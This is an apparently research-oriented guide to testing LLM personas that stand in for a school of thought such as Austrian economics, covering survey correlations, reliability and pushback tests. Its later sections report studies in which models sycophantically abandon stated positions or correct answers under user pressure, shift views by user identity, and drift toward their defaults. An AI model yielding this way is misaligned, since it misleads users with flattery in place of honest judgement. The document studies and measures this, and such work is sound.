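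The third example is the most revealing because the field and the view share little except the word "biology". A model could make the same mistake with a school, for instance by attributing Rothbard's view of reserves to every Austrian economist who specialises in banking.

#### Correlations across questions

Human philosophers' views on some questions predict their views on others. For example, those who think that everything is physical tend toward atheism (a correlation of about 0.52) and naturalism (about 0.62). Shi and Haupt computed the correlation for every pair of questions, among the humans and within each model, and then measured how closely the two sets matched. A perfect match would score 1. Claude scored highest, at 0.16, and Mistral and Qwen scored 0.04.

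They also used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions that account for as much of the variation in answers as possible. Six dimensions accounted for 22% of the variation in the humans' answers and 28% to 34% in the models'. The strongest human dimension combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind, while the strongest dimensions for GPT-4o and Claude consisted mainly of questions about consciousness. The models apparently group questions that sound alike, whereas philosophers' views connect across subjects.

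The low match scores are hard to interpret, because the human correlations are noisy. The philosophers answered only 19% of the questions. Any two questions therefore share about 10 respondents on average if people skipped questions independently, and about 53 if the same people answered both. A correlation near zero has a standard error of roughly 0.33 with 10 people and 0.14 with 53. Two groups of human philosophers might not match each other well on data this sparse, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The finding that simulated philosophers vary too little is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on correlations between questions.

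#### What preference training changed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Shi and Haupt built such pairs from an earlier PhilPapers survey, held in 2009. The preferred answer was a philosopher's actual position and the other was its reverse, with "accept" turned into "reject". They used 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers to train Llama 3.1 8B. The training minimises

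$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the original model, by more than it raises the probability of the rejected one.

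The model's correlations became much closer in size to the human ones, and a measure of the difference between the two distributions (0 if they are identical) fell from 0.155 to 0.062. But that measure doesn't account for which questions are correlated, and the match on individual pairs of questions rose only from 0.06 to 0.08.

Meanwhile, the simulated philosophers became more alike. Their average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too little data. The formula is a plausible cause because it doesn't reward disagreement between philosophers. Each example trains the model to avoid the opposite of one philosopher's view, even though another philosopher with much the same profile may hold that opposite view.

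### When the averages match

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The statements concern scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. The prompts described only the physicists' work but named the philosophers' positions in the debate, such as structural realism, so the philosophers' part of the experiment comes close to naming a school.

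The human and simulated groups gave similar average ratings. The physicists' ratings differed by 8.4 points per statement on average, and the philosophers' by 8.9. The largest gap for the philosophers was 21 points, on the statement that expresses structural realism.

The spread of the ratings was much less similar. On average, the standard deviation of the humans' ratings was 14.7 points higher than the simulations' for physicists and 12.2 points higher for philosophers. The humans' ratings often clustered toward one end of the scale or spread across all of it, while the simulated ratings had a single peak. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match with individual people can be limited.

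The simulated respondents were also more coherent than the humans. The coherence score runs from 0 to 50 and is higher when a person's ratings of realist and anti-realist statements vary less around one overall stance. Simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than human physicists, and simulated philosophers scored 5.0 points higher than human philosophers. Some of this difference may come from moderate answers, since someone who rates every statement 50 has no variation and gets a perfect score without holding any position.

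Among the humans, the philosophers scored 3.6 points higher than the physicists. This fits the idea that people who study a question professionally have more tightly connected views about it, although the weakness in the score applies here too.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the model's average answers can be close to the human members' even when its answers vary too little and follow too regular a pattern. The table below illustrates this with invented answers from four Austrian economists. The questions are whether fractional-reserve banking is stable in a free market and whether the state should guarantee a means-tested minimum income.

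| Member | Real: banking stable? | Real: minimum income? | Simulated: banking stable? | Simulated: minimum income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | no |
| D | no | no | no | no |
| Share answering yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The shares and the spread on each question are identical, but the correlation between the questions is 0 among the real members and 1 among the simulated ones. The simulated members are all either moderates or hardliners, so economists like B and C, who make up half of the real group, are missing. A user who consulted the simulated members would never find one who supports free banking but opposes a minimum income.

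A simulation can also make its members less consistent than real ones. Real Austrians' answers about whether fractional reserves are stable should correlate strongly with their answers about whether fractional reserves cause recessions, because the questions are closely linked. If a simulation shuffled those answers among its members, the averages would stay the same, but some members would contradict themselves.

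In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues found the same problem outside philosophy when they compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. Neither describing a person in the prompt nor training on survey data reproduced the correlations between answers. They recommend checking both the distribution of each answer and the correlations, because the distributions alone can hide differences between methods. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains one model to estimate how common each answer is and another to estimate which answers occur together. This improves the correlations, but the simulated answers still match human data less closely than a fresh sample of humans does.

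### Why noise looks like an improvement

Bang and colleagues examine over-constraint most closely, although their subjects are voters. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. One survey asked 622 people 14 questions on five topics, and most of them answered again ten days later.

Across the surveys, the simulated voters were more ideological than the humans. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the humans' answers. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Simulated members of the same party also differed less from one another than human members did.

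GPT-6.1 Sol, the only closed commercial model in the study, was the most extreme on all four of these measures. Its answers on unrelated issues were 4.6 times as correlated as the humans', and its spread within parties was 41% of theirs. This result comes from a single survey, and the model answered all 14 questions at once, whereas the two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered each one separately. This may have made its answers more consistent with each other. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that using a more capable model will be enough to fix the problem.

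Users can try to loosen a simulation by raising the temperature, adding invented life stories, or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. All three lowered the correlations on Qwen, but mainly because the answers became more random. Randomness weakens correlations by a known amount. If the stable part of two answers correlates at $r$ and their test-retest reliabilities are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation that a survey finds is

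$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

A simulated school with an underlying correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5 shows an observed correlation of 0.30, and so does a human school with an underlying correlation of 0.375 and a reliability of 0.8. A tester who compared only the observed correlations would conclude that the simulation matches the human school perfectly, even though its members are more doctrinaire than the real ones and half of the variation in their answers is chance.

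Test-retest reliability exposes the difference. Bang and colleagues calculate it for a question as

$$R = \frac{\text{variance between personas}}{\text{variance between personas} + \text{variance within a persona}}.$$

The first quantity is how much the personas' average answers differ from one another, and the second is how much one persona's answers vary when the same question is repeated. A reliability of 1 means all the variation comes from stable differences between personas.

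With Qwen, the best versions of the usual remedies reached only 33% to 59% of human reliability on the survey with the ten-day retest. Humans switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases, compared with 15% to 18% for these simulated voters. A researcher who surveyed them twice would report changes of opinion that never happened. When Bang and colleagues made the same personas answer as reliably as humans, most of the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

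### Giving each persona its own stable differences

Their remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas, makes personas differ from one another in ways that stay fixed. It has four steps:

1. **Draw hidden traits for each persona.** These are a level of political engagement, the importance of six basic values, and a set of departures from the views of people with similar politics. A persona might be "somewhat more conservative" than its allies on climate and "noticeably more liberal" on banks. Following Converse, departures become more frequent as engagement falls. Highly engaged personas have none, while those with low engagement depart from their side on about four topics in five.
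2. **Ask the question and read the probabilities.** The model receives the description, and the researchers record how likely it is to choose each option.
3. **Sharpen the probabilities.** They raise each probability to the power $1/0.15$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A split of 60% to 40% becomes 94% to 6%, so the persona nearly always repeats itself.
4. **Match published totals.** They shift the simulated answers along the scale until the overall shares, or the shares within each party, equal those in a human sample. The method preserves the personas' order on each question, so it keeps most of the pattern that the traits created.

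To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues held reliability at 90% of the human level and measured how far each method's correlations were from the human ones. This error was smallest for their method in all six combinations of open model and survey. On the ten-day survey with Qwen, it was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Most of the gain vanished when they replaced the political traits with hobbies and routines, so the longer prompt can't explain most of the improvement.

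An error of 1.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect simulation would score. The study estimates this by comparing two human samples from the same survey. Two samples of real people never match exactly, and the error between these two was 1.10, which the study calls the human floor. The new method closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and that floor.

The remedy works only on topics that appear in the description, because departures on some topics don't make the personas more varied on others. With it, Gemma's personas became too stable, changing sides in only 0.4% of cases. The calibration requires published survey results, and sharpening requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

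The method helped GPT-6.1 Sol when only the overall totals were matched, but made it worse when the totals within each party were matched too. The model applied a stated departure to every question on the topic, so its answers within a topic became about twice as correlated as the humans'. Its answers were already at least as reliable as people's, so noisy answers are a problem with the open models.

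To adapt the first step to a school, the tester could assign each persona to a branch and give it a few fixed disagreements with that branch. One persona might generally follow Mises but side with the free bankers on reserves. The tester should take these disagreements from a survey or from members' writings, since invented ones could replace one caricature with another. Converse's rule about engagement probably needs to be changed for a school, because its experts are all highly engaged and still disagree.

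### Counting the different patterns

A quick check for uniformity is to count the distinct combinations of answers the simulated members give. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) did this with a security game in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*. Each of 929 people played an attacker and estimated the probability that new protection was in place at one target, at another, or at both. They then chose which target to attack, if any. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 once for each player, with that player's demographic details in the prompt.

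The humans gave 340 different combinations of the three probabilities, and the untuned model gave 19. The model almost always chose to attack the target it had rated most likely to be protected. Its answers were far more uniform than the humans' but less coherent, so giving uniform answers doesn't prove that a model has a coherent worldview.

Training the models on small samples of the human data, the smallest from about 30 people, raised the number of combinations to between 244 and 374. The models' answers were distributed more like the humans' answers, and their choices fitted their stated beliefs better. But one trained model gave more combinations than the humans did, and none reliably reproduced the statistical relationships in the original experiment. The beliefs in this game were probability estimates, which are easier to vary than positions in a school of thought. Although a high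 count may only reflect noise, a low count is a clear warning for a simulated school.

### A procedure for a school

These results suggest the following comparison:

1. Choose ten to twenty questions that divide the school's members, and add a few on which they agree.
2. Ask real members, keep each person's answers together, and repeat the survey with at least some of them a week or two later.
3. Write a separate profile for each simulated member. State its branch and general leanings, but not its answers to the test questions, or the test will only show that the model can read the profile.
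4. Put each question to each simulated member in a new conversation, at least twice and in more than one wording.
5. Compare the simulated and human members on the share giving each answer, the correlation between each pair of questions, and test-retest reliability.
6. Split the human members at random into two halves and compare the halves with each other in the same way. Repeat this many times, and use the average difference as the floor.

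The correlations have to be interpreted together with the reliability, because noise in the answers weakens correlations. If the simulated members are as reliable as the humans but their answers correlate more strongly on questions that the premises leave open, the simulation is a caricature. If the correlations match but the simulated members' reliability is low, the simulation is probably still a caricature, with noise masking the stronger correlations. Weak correlations with good reliability suggest that the model has missed a connection that real members make.

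The floor matters most for small schools. With 60 human respondents, each half contains 30, so a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.19. For any one pair of questions, the correlations in the two halves will typically differ by around 0.2 by chance. The tester can detect a simulation that turns a correlation of 0.1 into 0.8, but one that turns it into 0.3 will look much like another sample of humans.

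Many schools have no existing survey of their members. The best option is then to run a small one, since even 20 members can show that a question divides the school. If that isn't possible, the tester can treat published authors as respondents and record each author's position on each question in a table, leaving a blank where the author never addressed it. For the Austrians, the table would include Hayek's positions on the minimum wage and the minimum income, and each author's position on bank reserves.

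Such a table supports a weaker test, which checks whether the simulated members divide where the authors do and whether combinations like Hayek's appear at all. The table can't supply targets for the correlations or the shares, because authors who publish on a dispute aren't a random sample of the school and may well hold firmer views than the members who stay out of it. It also gives no human figure for reliability, so the tester should report the personas' reliability without calling it realistic. A simulation clearly fails this test if a known dispute is missing, but it could reproduce every known dispute and still be more orderly than the real school.

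## Testing a position against objections and user pushback

A survey records what a persona answers when nobody disagrees with it. Pushback is a user's disagreement, doubt or counterargument after the model has stated a position. An Austrian persona that passes every linked question in a survey may still end up supporting the minimum wage after three messages of pushback. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user sycophancy.

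Researchers have tested sycophancy mostly on factual questions, where the correct answer shows whether a model improved its answer by changing it. Studies of opinions usually test the model without a persona. The closest evidence on models that speak for a school of thought comes from studies in which models are told to defend one side of a debate or play partisans.

### Five kinds of pressure

Suppose the persona has just opposed a minimum wage. The tester can challenge it in several ways:

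- **Bare doubt.** The user asks "Are you sure?" and gives neither a view nor a reason.
- **Repeated disagreement.** The user rejects every reply in the same words.
- **A claim of authority.** The user claims to be a professor of labour economics, or claims that the experts agree with each other and not with the persona.
- **A counterargument.** The user argues that an employer with no local competitors can pay workers less than their output is worth, so a legal minimum could raise pay without costing jobs.
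- **An adaptive opponent.** A person or a second model reads each reply and writes the next challenge to fit it.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, compares most of these on the same items. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, labelled texts (as safe or unsafe, for example), and the researchers then disputed the labels for up to ten turns. Mild doubt, a counterargument and a claim of expertise each left about 80% of the labels standing, and repeating them beyond the second turn achieved almost nothing more. An invented consensus of three reviewers was the strongest opening and left about 73%. The adaptive opponent began no better than mild doubt but kept gaining ground, and only about half of the labels survived ten turns. (The rates by task are higher, with 62% to 91% of labels changing under the adaptive opponent, possibly because they count changes differently.)

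These were judging tasks, and most had a correct answer. A few involved judging whether replies to political prompts hedge or refuse, but in none did the model have to give its own political opinion. The researchers chose items likely to leave a judge uncertain, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary items.

Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its labels under trivial variations such as repeating the question, the lowest rate of the nine models, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. High test-retest reliability therefore doesn't guarantee that a persona will withstand an objection.

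A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is also a poor predictor of its resistance to another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven frontier models and finds that their ranking under a bare challenge is almost unrelated to their ranking under an opposing opinion. Benchmarks often use only one of these kinds of pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that each benchmark fixes its own wording, number of turns and choice of whether the user names an answer, though any of these may affect the result. It also cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models that are now old.

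Pushback that appeals to authority is the hardest kind to interpret, because a speaker's expertise can be a good reason to change one's mind. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis. Similarly, an Austrian persona could reasonably take a labour economist's word for what hotels pay their cleaners. It has much less reason to give up a premise because most economists reject it, since Austrian economists already know this and hold the premise anyway.

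### What counts as giving in

Suppose the persona argues against the minimum wage, and the user replies that hotel cleaners can't live on their pay, so the law has to step in. The persona could respond in at least four ways.

| Outcome | The persona's reply | How it relates to the school |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Such low pay is a real hardship, but a minimum above the market wage would cost some cleaners their jobs. | Same verdict, same reason |
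| Qualifies | A minimum no higher than hotels already pay would cost no jobs, though it wouldn't raise anyone's pay either. | Mises's argument covers only minimums above the market level |
| Makes a concession the school allows | The state may guarantee a minimum income to people who can't earn a living, but it should leave wages alone. | Hayek held this view |
| Flips | A moderate, carefully set minimum wage would help the cleaners. | The persona drops the premise and gives no Austrian reason |

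The concession on income and the flip on wages both yield something to the user, so a judge model that checks only for softening will fail to distinguish them. The tester should use the map of the school to list the permitted concessions in advance, and give the judge that list.

A persona can also change its position and still belong to the school. A follower of Rothbard who comes to accept fractional-reserve banking after hearing the free bankers' case is still an Austrian. The change is a failure only if the system prompt assigned the persona to Rothbard's branch.

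*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) records the model's stance on the proposition in each reply, and separately whether the reply challenges, qualifies, accepts or amplifies the user's argument. This distinguishes accepting an argument from changing sides, since Hayek, for example, might accept that low pay causes hardship and still hold his position. The paper's panels of judge models agreed well with human labels, with F1 scores of about 91 out of 100 for stance and 87 for the reaction to the argument.

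Expressing sympathy does not concede a position. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score a model's firmness separately from how it acknowledges what the user has said about their own life. They warn that a test that counts every kind word as a concession rewards cold, dismissive models. If a user mentions that her brother earns the minimum wage, a persona that opposes the minimum wage can say that this must be hard for him and still oppose it.

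Pulipaka and colleagues also separate resisting pressure from responding to new evidence. A model fails to resist pressure if it changes its position because the user insists, and it fails to respond to evidence if it keeps its position when the facts change. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the same distinction for factual questions, between unsupported yielding, which is abandoning a correct answer when the user offers no new information, and rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. As its title indicates, suppressing unsupported yielding can impair rational updating.

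A school's positions have no answer key, so the tester has to judge whether the user's new information affects a premise. If the user corrects the hotel cleaners' current wage from $17 to $27, the proposed $25 minimum no longer exceeds the market wage, and the persona should withdraw its prediction of job losses. Every test should include a few such corrections to catch a persona that keeps its position even when a premise turns out to be false.

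### Four versions of the same conversation

Some flips would have happened without any pushback. To find out how many, the tester saves the conversation just after the persona's first answer and continues it in four ways:

1. Repeat the question.
2. Ask the persona, neutrally, to reconsider.
3. Disagree, and argue for the model's default view.
4. Disagree, and argue for a view on the far side of the persona's position from the default.

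To test pushback both toward and away from the model's default view, the persona needs a position that lies between two alternatives. If the model favours a minimum wage by default, a user can't push a persona that wants to abolish it any further from that default. A Hayekian view of income support works better, because a means-tested minimum income lies between no state support and an unconditional payment to everyone. Suppose the model prefers the unconditional payment in the default run. One user then argues for that payment and another argues for no state support. The persona flips if it gives up the means-tested income for either alternative.

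With 100 conversations in each version, the invented results might look like this:

| Version | Flips per 100 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 8 |
| Ask for reconsideration | 12 |
| Push toward the default | 40 |
| Push away from the default | 18 |

Eight flips are noise, and the request to reconsider adds four. The push away from the default adds another six, which suggests deference to the user, since the default gives the model no reason to move that way. The push toward the default produces 22 more flips than the push away. If the two arguments are equally strong, that excess suggests reversion. (Comparing the new answers with the default answers is a separate measurement.)

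A slightly more careful reading allows for the default also holding the model back when the user pushes away from it. Let $b$ be the flips under neutral reconsideration, $d$ the effect of deference and $p$ the pull of the default. If these simply add up,

$$b + d + p = 40, \qquad b + d - p = 18, \qquad b = 12,$$

which gives $d = 17$ and $p = 11$. Deference is then a larger influence than the pull of the default, although the simpler reading suggested the reverse. The data can't settle which reading is right, so the tester should report the four raw rates.

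If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the excess of 22 runs from about 10 to 34, so some excess is nearly certain. The interval for the six flips attributed to deference runs from about −4 to 16, so chance could explain them. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 550 conversations per version.

The tester should also record the direction of the flips in the two control versions. If 9 of the 12 flips after a request to reconsider go toward the default, the persona is already reverting without hearing an argument. Subtracting those 9 from the flips after a push toward the default leaves 31, and subtracting the other 3 from the flips after a push away leaves 15. The users' arguments therefore account for a difference of 16 rather than 22.

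#### Why the controls are necessary

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a study can greatly overstate conformity if it doesn't measure how often a model changes its answers when asked again alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered factual multiple-choice questions separately. Wherever they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, or after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers when alone, 47% after seeing the other answers and 51% after seeing the reasoning as well.

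Without the control, in which each copy answered again alone, the 47% would have looked like conformity. More than half of those changes were on items where the same copy also changed its answer when alone. Of the answers that did not change in the control, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer under pressure. That pressure came from other models rather than a user, and the copies presumably disagree on the questions they are least sure of, so a tester can use the method but should not expect the same rates. Rates also vary widely between models. When answering again alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

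Hao and colleagues also tested the wording of the control on 198 hard science questions. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, so repetition and reconsideration should be separate versions of the control. Across three fresh runs of the same question, 22.4% of pairs of answers disagreed, more than under either instruction. A model apparently changes its answer less often when it can see its earlier one, so retesting in fresh conversations, which suits a survey, would overstate the noise in a pushback test.

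The first answer also needs to take the same form in every version of the test. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that giving the model a reason for its answer makes the answer more stable, but less so when the user pushes back than when they don't. If a persona gives its reasons in one version and only its conclusion in another, the tester can't compare the two.

### How soon and how often a stance flips

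Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) come close to testing an assigned persona in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, includes debates on 100 questions of opinion, such as whether biofuel is a sustainable way to cut emissions. They gave each model a side, told it to keep to that side, and then disagreed four times in the same words, without giving a reason. GPT-4o judged whether each of the model's five replies still supported the assigned side.

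They use two measures. Let $y_t$ be 1 if reply $t$ supports the stance and 0 if it doesn't. Then, averaged over conversations,

$$\text{Turn of Flip} = \text{the first } t \text{ with } y_t = 0, \qquad \text{Number of Flips} = \sum_t [y_t \neq y_{t-1}].$$

Some published Turn of Flip averages are below 1, so turn numbering must start at 0, and a conversation with no flip presumably scores 5. A higher Turn of Flip and a lower Number of Flips are better.

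| Model | Turn of Flip | Number of Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |

The smallest Qwen model usually lost its stance by the second reply and then changed sides repeatedly. The larger models almost never changed their stance, even though all of them are at least a year and a half old. Repetition alone is therefore probably too weak a test for a current model that is clearly instructed to keep its position.

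The same models did worse on a factual test of false beliefs, in which the user's question contained a mistaken assumption and later messages defended it with anecdotes and growing confidence. GPT-4o's Turn of Flip was 2.92, compared with 4.67 in the debates. Unlike the debates, this test did not instruct the models to hold a position, which may account for part of the difference, though the tests also differ in other ways. A system prompt that contains only "answer as an Austrian economist" also lacks that instruction.

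Both measures need care when the model speaks for a school of thought. Number of Flips is 1 for a persona that gives in immediately and never recovers, but 2 for one that wavers briefly and returns to its position, so the worse persona gets the better score. Turn of Flip doesn't distinguish temporary lapses from permanent ones. It also counts neutral replies as failures, so a concession by a Hayekian persona might count as a flip. Reporting the outcome of every turn avoids these problems and takes little space.

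### When the user has an argument

Pushback that includes an argument needs a different test, because a good argument may deserve a concession. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used factual multiple-choice questions in *Who Flips?* to isolate the argument's effect. They had models write arguments for wrong answers. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and, in a new session, showed it one of these arguments without saying that anyone disagreed.

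The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten changed no model's rate by more than 10.5 points, and the most stable models tended to abandon slightly fewer answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the rate by 7.1 points on average. When the models challenged one another, which model was being challenged explained 77% of the variation, and which model was arguing explained 12%. These rates include any changes that plain repetition would have caused, and the models ran with their reasoning modes off.

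In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) asked four older models without a persona to rate 62 political propositions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then to rate them again with a supporting or refuting argument. When a refuting argument followed the model's first answer, the ratings moved by an average of 0.96 to 1.44 points, depending on the model.

Those averages ignore direction, so they don't by themselves show persuasion. Mistral's ratings moved by 1.43 points on average, but its overall mean fell only from −0.30 to −0.54. Llama's mean rose from −0.31 to 0.07 when the refuting argument came with the question. Much of the movement apparently went against the argument, which looks more like instability than deference.

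How firmly a model holds a position also depends on the question. The models in Kaur's study hardly moved on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but readily changed their ratings on whether charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does. Alali and colleagues found two issues on which no model changed its stance, but a brief counterargument made GPT-5 deny that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring. An average flip rate for a school could hide one or two positions that the model abandons every time, so the tester should report the rate for each question.

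#### Are the arguments equally strong?

Elbouanani and colleagues provide the best evidence on how hard this condition is to meet. They ran about 150,000 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user argued about political propositions with one of four Qwen and Llama models, none of which had a persona. In one part of the experiment, the user defended either the progressive or the conservative answer to each proposition, using arguments typical of the left, the centre or the right.

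After the first turn, the models accepted or amplified 40.3% of the arguments for progressive positions and 7.3% of those for conservative ones. By the fifth turn the figures were 68.4% and 26.7%. Some of the gap exists because the models already agreed with many of the progressive positions, but persistence raised both rates and raised the progressive one by more.

Whether the models accepted an argument depended on the values behind it as well as its conclusion. By the last turn, they accepted arguments for conservative positions 37.0% of the time when the user argued from the values of the left, and 10.8% of the time when the user argued from those of the radical right. A tester could mistake a difference like this for reversion. If the user who favours a universal income talks about dignity and hardship, while the user who opposes all support talks about national tradition, their arguments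 differ in values as well as direction. It would be better to base both arguments on the same value, such as the long-run welfare of the poor, and have people who don't know the purpose of the test rate their strength. A model is a bad rater because it may rate the argument for its own default view as stronger.

Simulated users may also press harder than real ones. When Elbouanani and colleagues replayed arguments that people had written on Debate.org, the models accepted or amplified them in about 21% of final replies. With simulated users who could choose their own side, the figure was about 55%. The Debate.org users had been arguing with each other, while the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing the model.

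### Who the user claims to be

A persona may also change its position because of who the user is rather than what the user argues. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tells commercial assistants the user's political identity and presses them for an opinion on Catalan independence. On a scale where higher numbers favour independence, one assistant's answers averaged 1.74 for strongly unionist users and 9.81 for strongly pro-independence users.

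The audit also shows how a change in the average answer can mislead. For strongly unionist users, Grok's average answer fell from 2.80 to 1.23 between the first question and the last pushback. But Grok mostly refused to answer at first, giving only five answers at the start and 45 at the end, so the average may have fallen without Grok changing any position it had stated. A table of flips therefore needs a separate column for refusals, and should count a flip only when the model had already stated a position.

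Personal stories can add pressure even when users don't reveal their politics. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had one copy of a large Qwen model defend positions on SYCON-Bench's debate topics against another copy for ten rounds. The defender abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger drew on invented personal experience than when it argued generically. A user who mentions a brother on the minimum wage may therefore be a harder test than a professor of labour economics.

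Neither experiment assigns the model a school of thought. A tester could directly adapt the design of *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), in which the system prompt assigns the model a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and the user reveals a political identity, an opinion, both or neither. With a persona from the Austrian school of economics, the tester could compare a user who says only that she is a trade unionist with one who says only that she favours a higher minimum wage. If the model changes its position only for the first user, it is responding to her identity, since she hasn't disagreed with anything.

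### When disagreement makes a persona more partisan

Pushback doesn't always weaken an assigned ideology. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models play eight personas, from far left to far right, in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each persona replied either to the opening post or to the counterargument that the poster had found most convincing.

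A judge model scored each reply from 0.9 to 4.6, and no humans checked the scores. The score gave 60% of the weight to how well the reply matched the assigned ideology, 30% to its forcefulness and 10% to explicit ideological markers. The four models averaged between 3.39 and 3.75 when replying to the post, and between 3.88 and 4.05 when replying to the counterargument. The share of extreme replies from the far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64% to 69–85%.

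This finding conflicts less with the others than it seems. The personas hadn't stated a position before they saw the counterargument, and they replied only once, so they had nothing to retract. An opposing argument gives a persona something specific to attack, and its first answer may well be its most partisan. Forcefulness also raises the score, with one extra point for it on the judge's five-point scale adding 0.3 even if the substance stays the same.

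Still, the result points to a failure that a flip rate can't detect. An Austrian persona that starts by opposing the minimum wage and ends by calling every form of public assistance theft hasn't switched sides, but it has moved toward caricature. A tester will notice this only by scoring how strong a position each reply takes, as well as which side it is on.

### How far people move

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, compared models with people directly. In an earlier experiment, 341 participants rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated the same statements, and could then revise their ratings. The researchers gave 12 open models each participant's demographic details and personality scores and took the models through the same steps.

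The people changed their ratings less than the models did. The researchers also correlated the gap between a participant's first rating and the others' average with the change that followed. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. It reached 0.55 for the smallest Llama.

Some of the extra movement may be noise, because the models ran at a high temperature (1.2). The statements were partly factual, and two-thirds of them were false. Participants saw other people's views but faced no direct challenge. The personas had no stated beliefs to defend, whereas a persona that speaks for a school of thought has premises that should make it steadier.

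People did change their positions, though, so a flip rate of zero is the wrong target for a simulated school. Comparable figures for economists whose views are challenged are hard to find, but a tester who has already surveyed members of the school can put the same scripted objections to them. Twenty members would give only a rough flip rate, but their replies would also show which concessions members make, so the tester could correct the list given to the judge.

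## Telling whether positions move toward the model's own views

An Austrian-school persona that softens its opposition to the minimum wage may be moving toward the model's default views, the opinions of whoever it is talking to, the noncommittal middle of the scale, or the facts. These often lie in the same direction, so a tester needs to measure the movement and use controls that distinguish between them. The relevant experiments used simulated partisans, debaters and commentators on political statements rather than members of a school of thought.

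### The reversion share

This section uses an illustrative measure, the reversion share, which doesn't come from any published study. It compares three lists of answers to the same questions: the school's positions $s$, the model's default positions $d$ and the persona's current answers $x$.

$$\text{reversion share} = \frac{(x-s)\cdot(d-s)}{|d-s|^2}$$

The dot means the tester multiplies the two differences for each question and adds the results. A share of 0 means no net movement toward the default, 1 means movement all the way there, and a negative share means movement away from it.

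Suppose a Hayekian persona answers three questions on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour). All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | School $s$ | Default $d$ | Now $x$ | $x-s$ | $d-s$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cuts in a recession | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bailouts of failing banks | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An unconditional income for everyone | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

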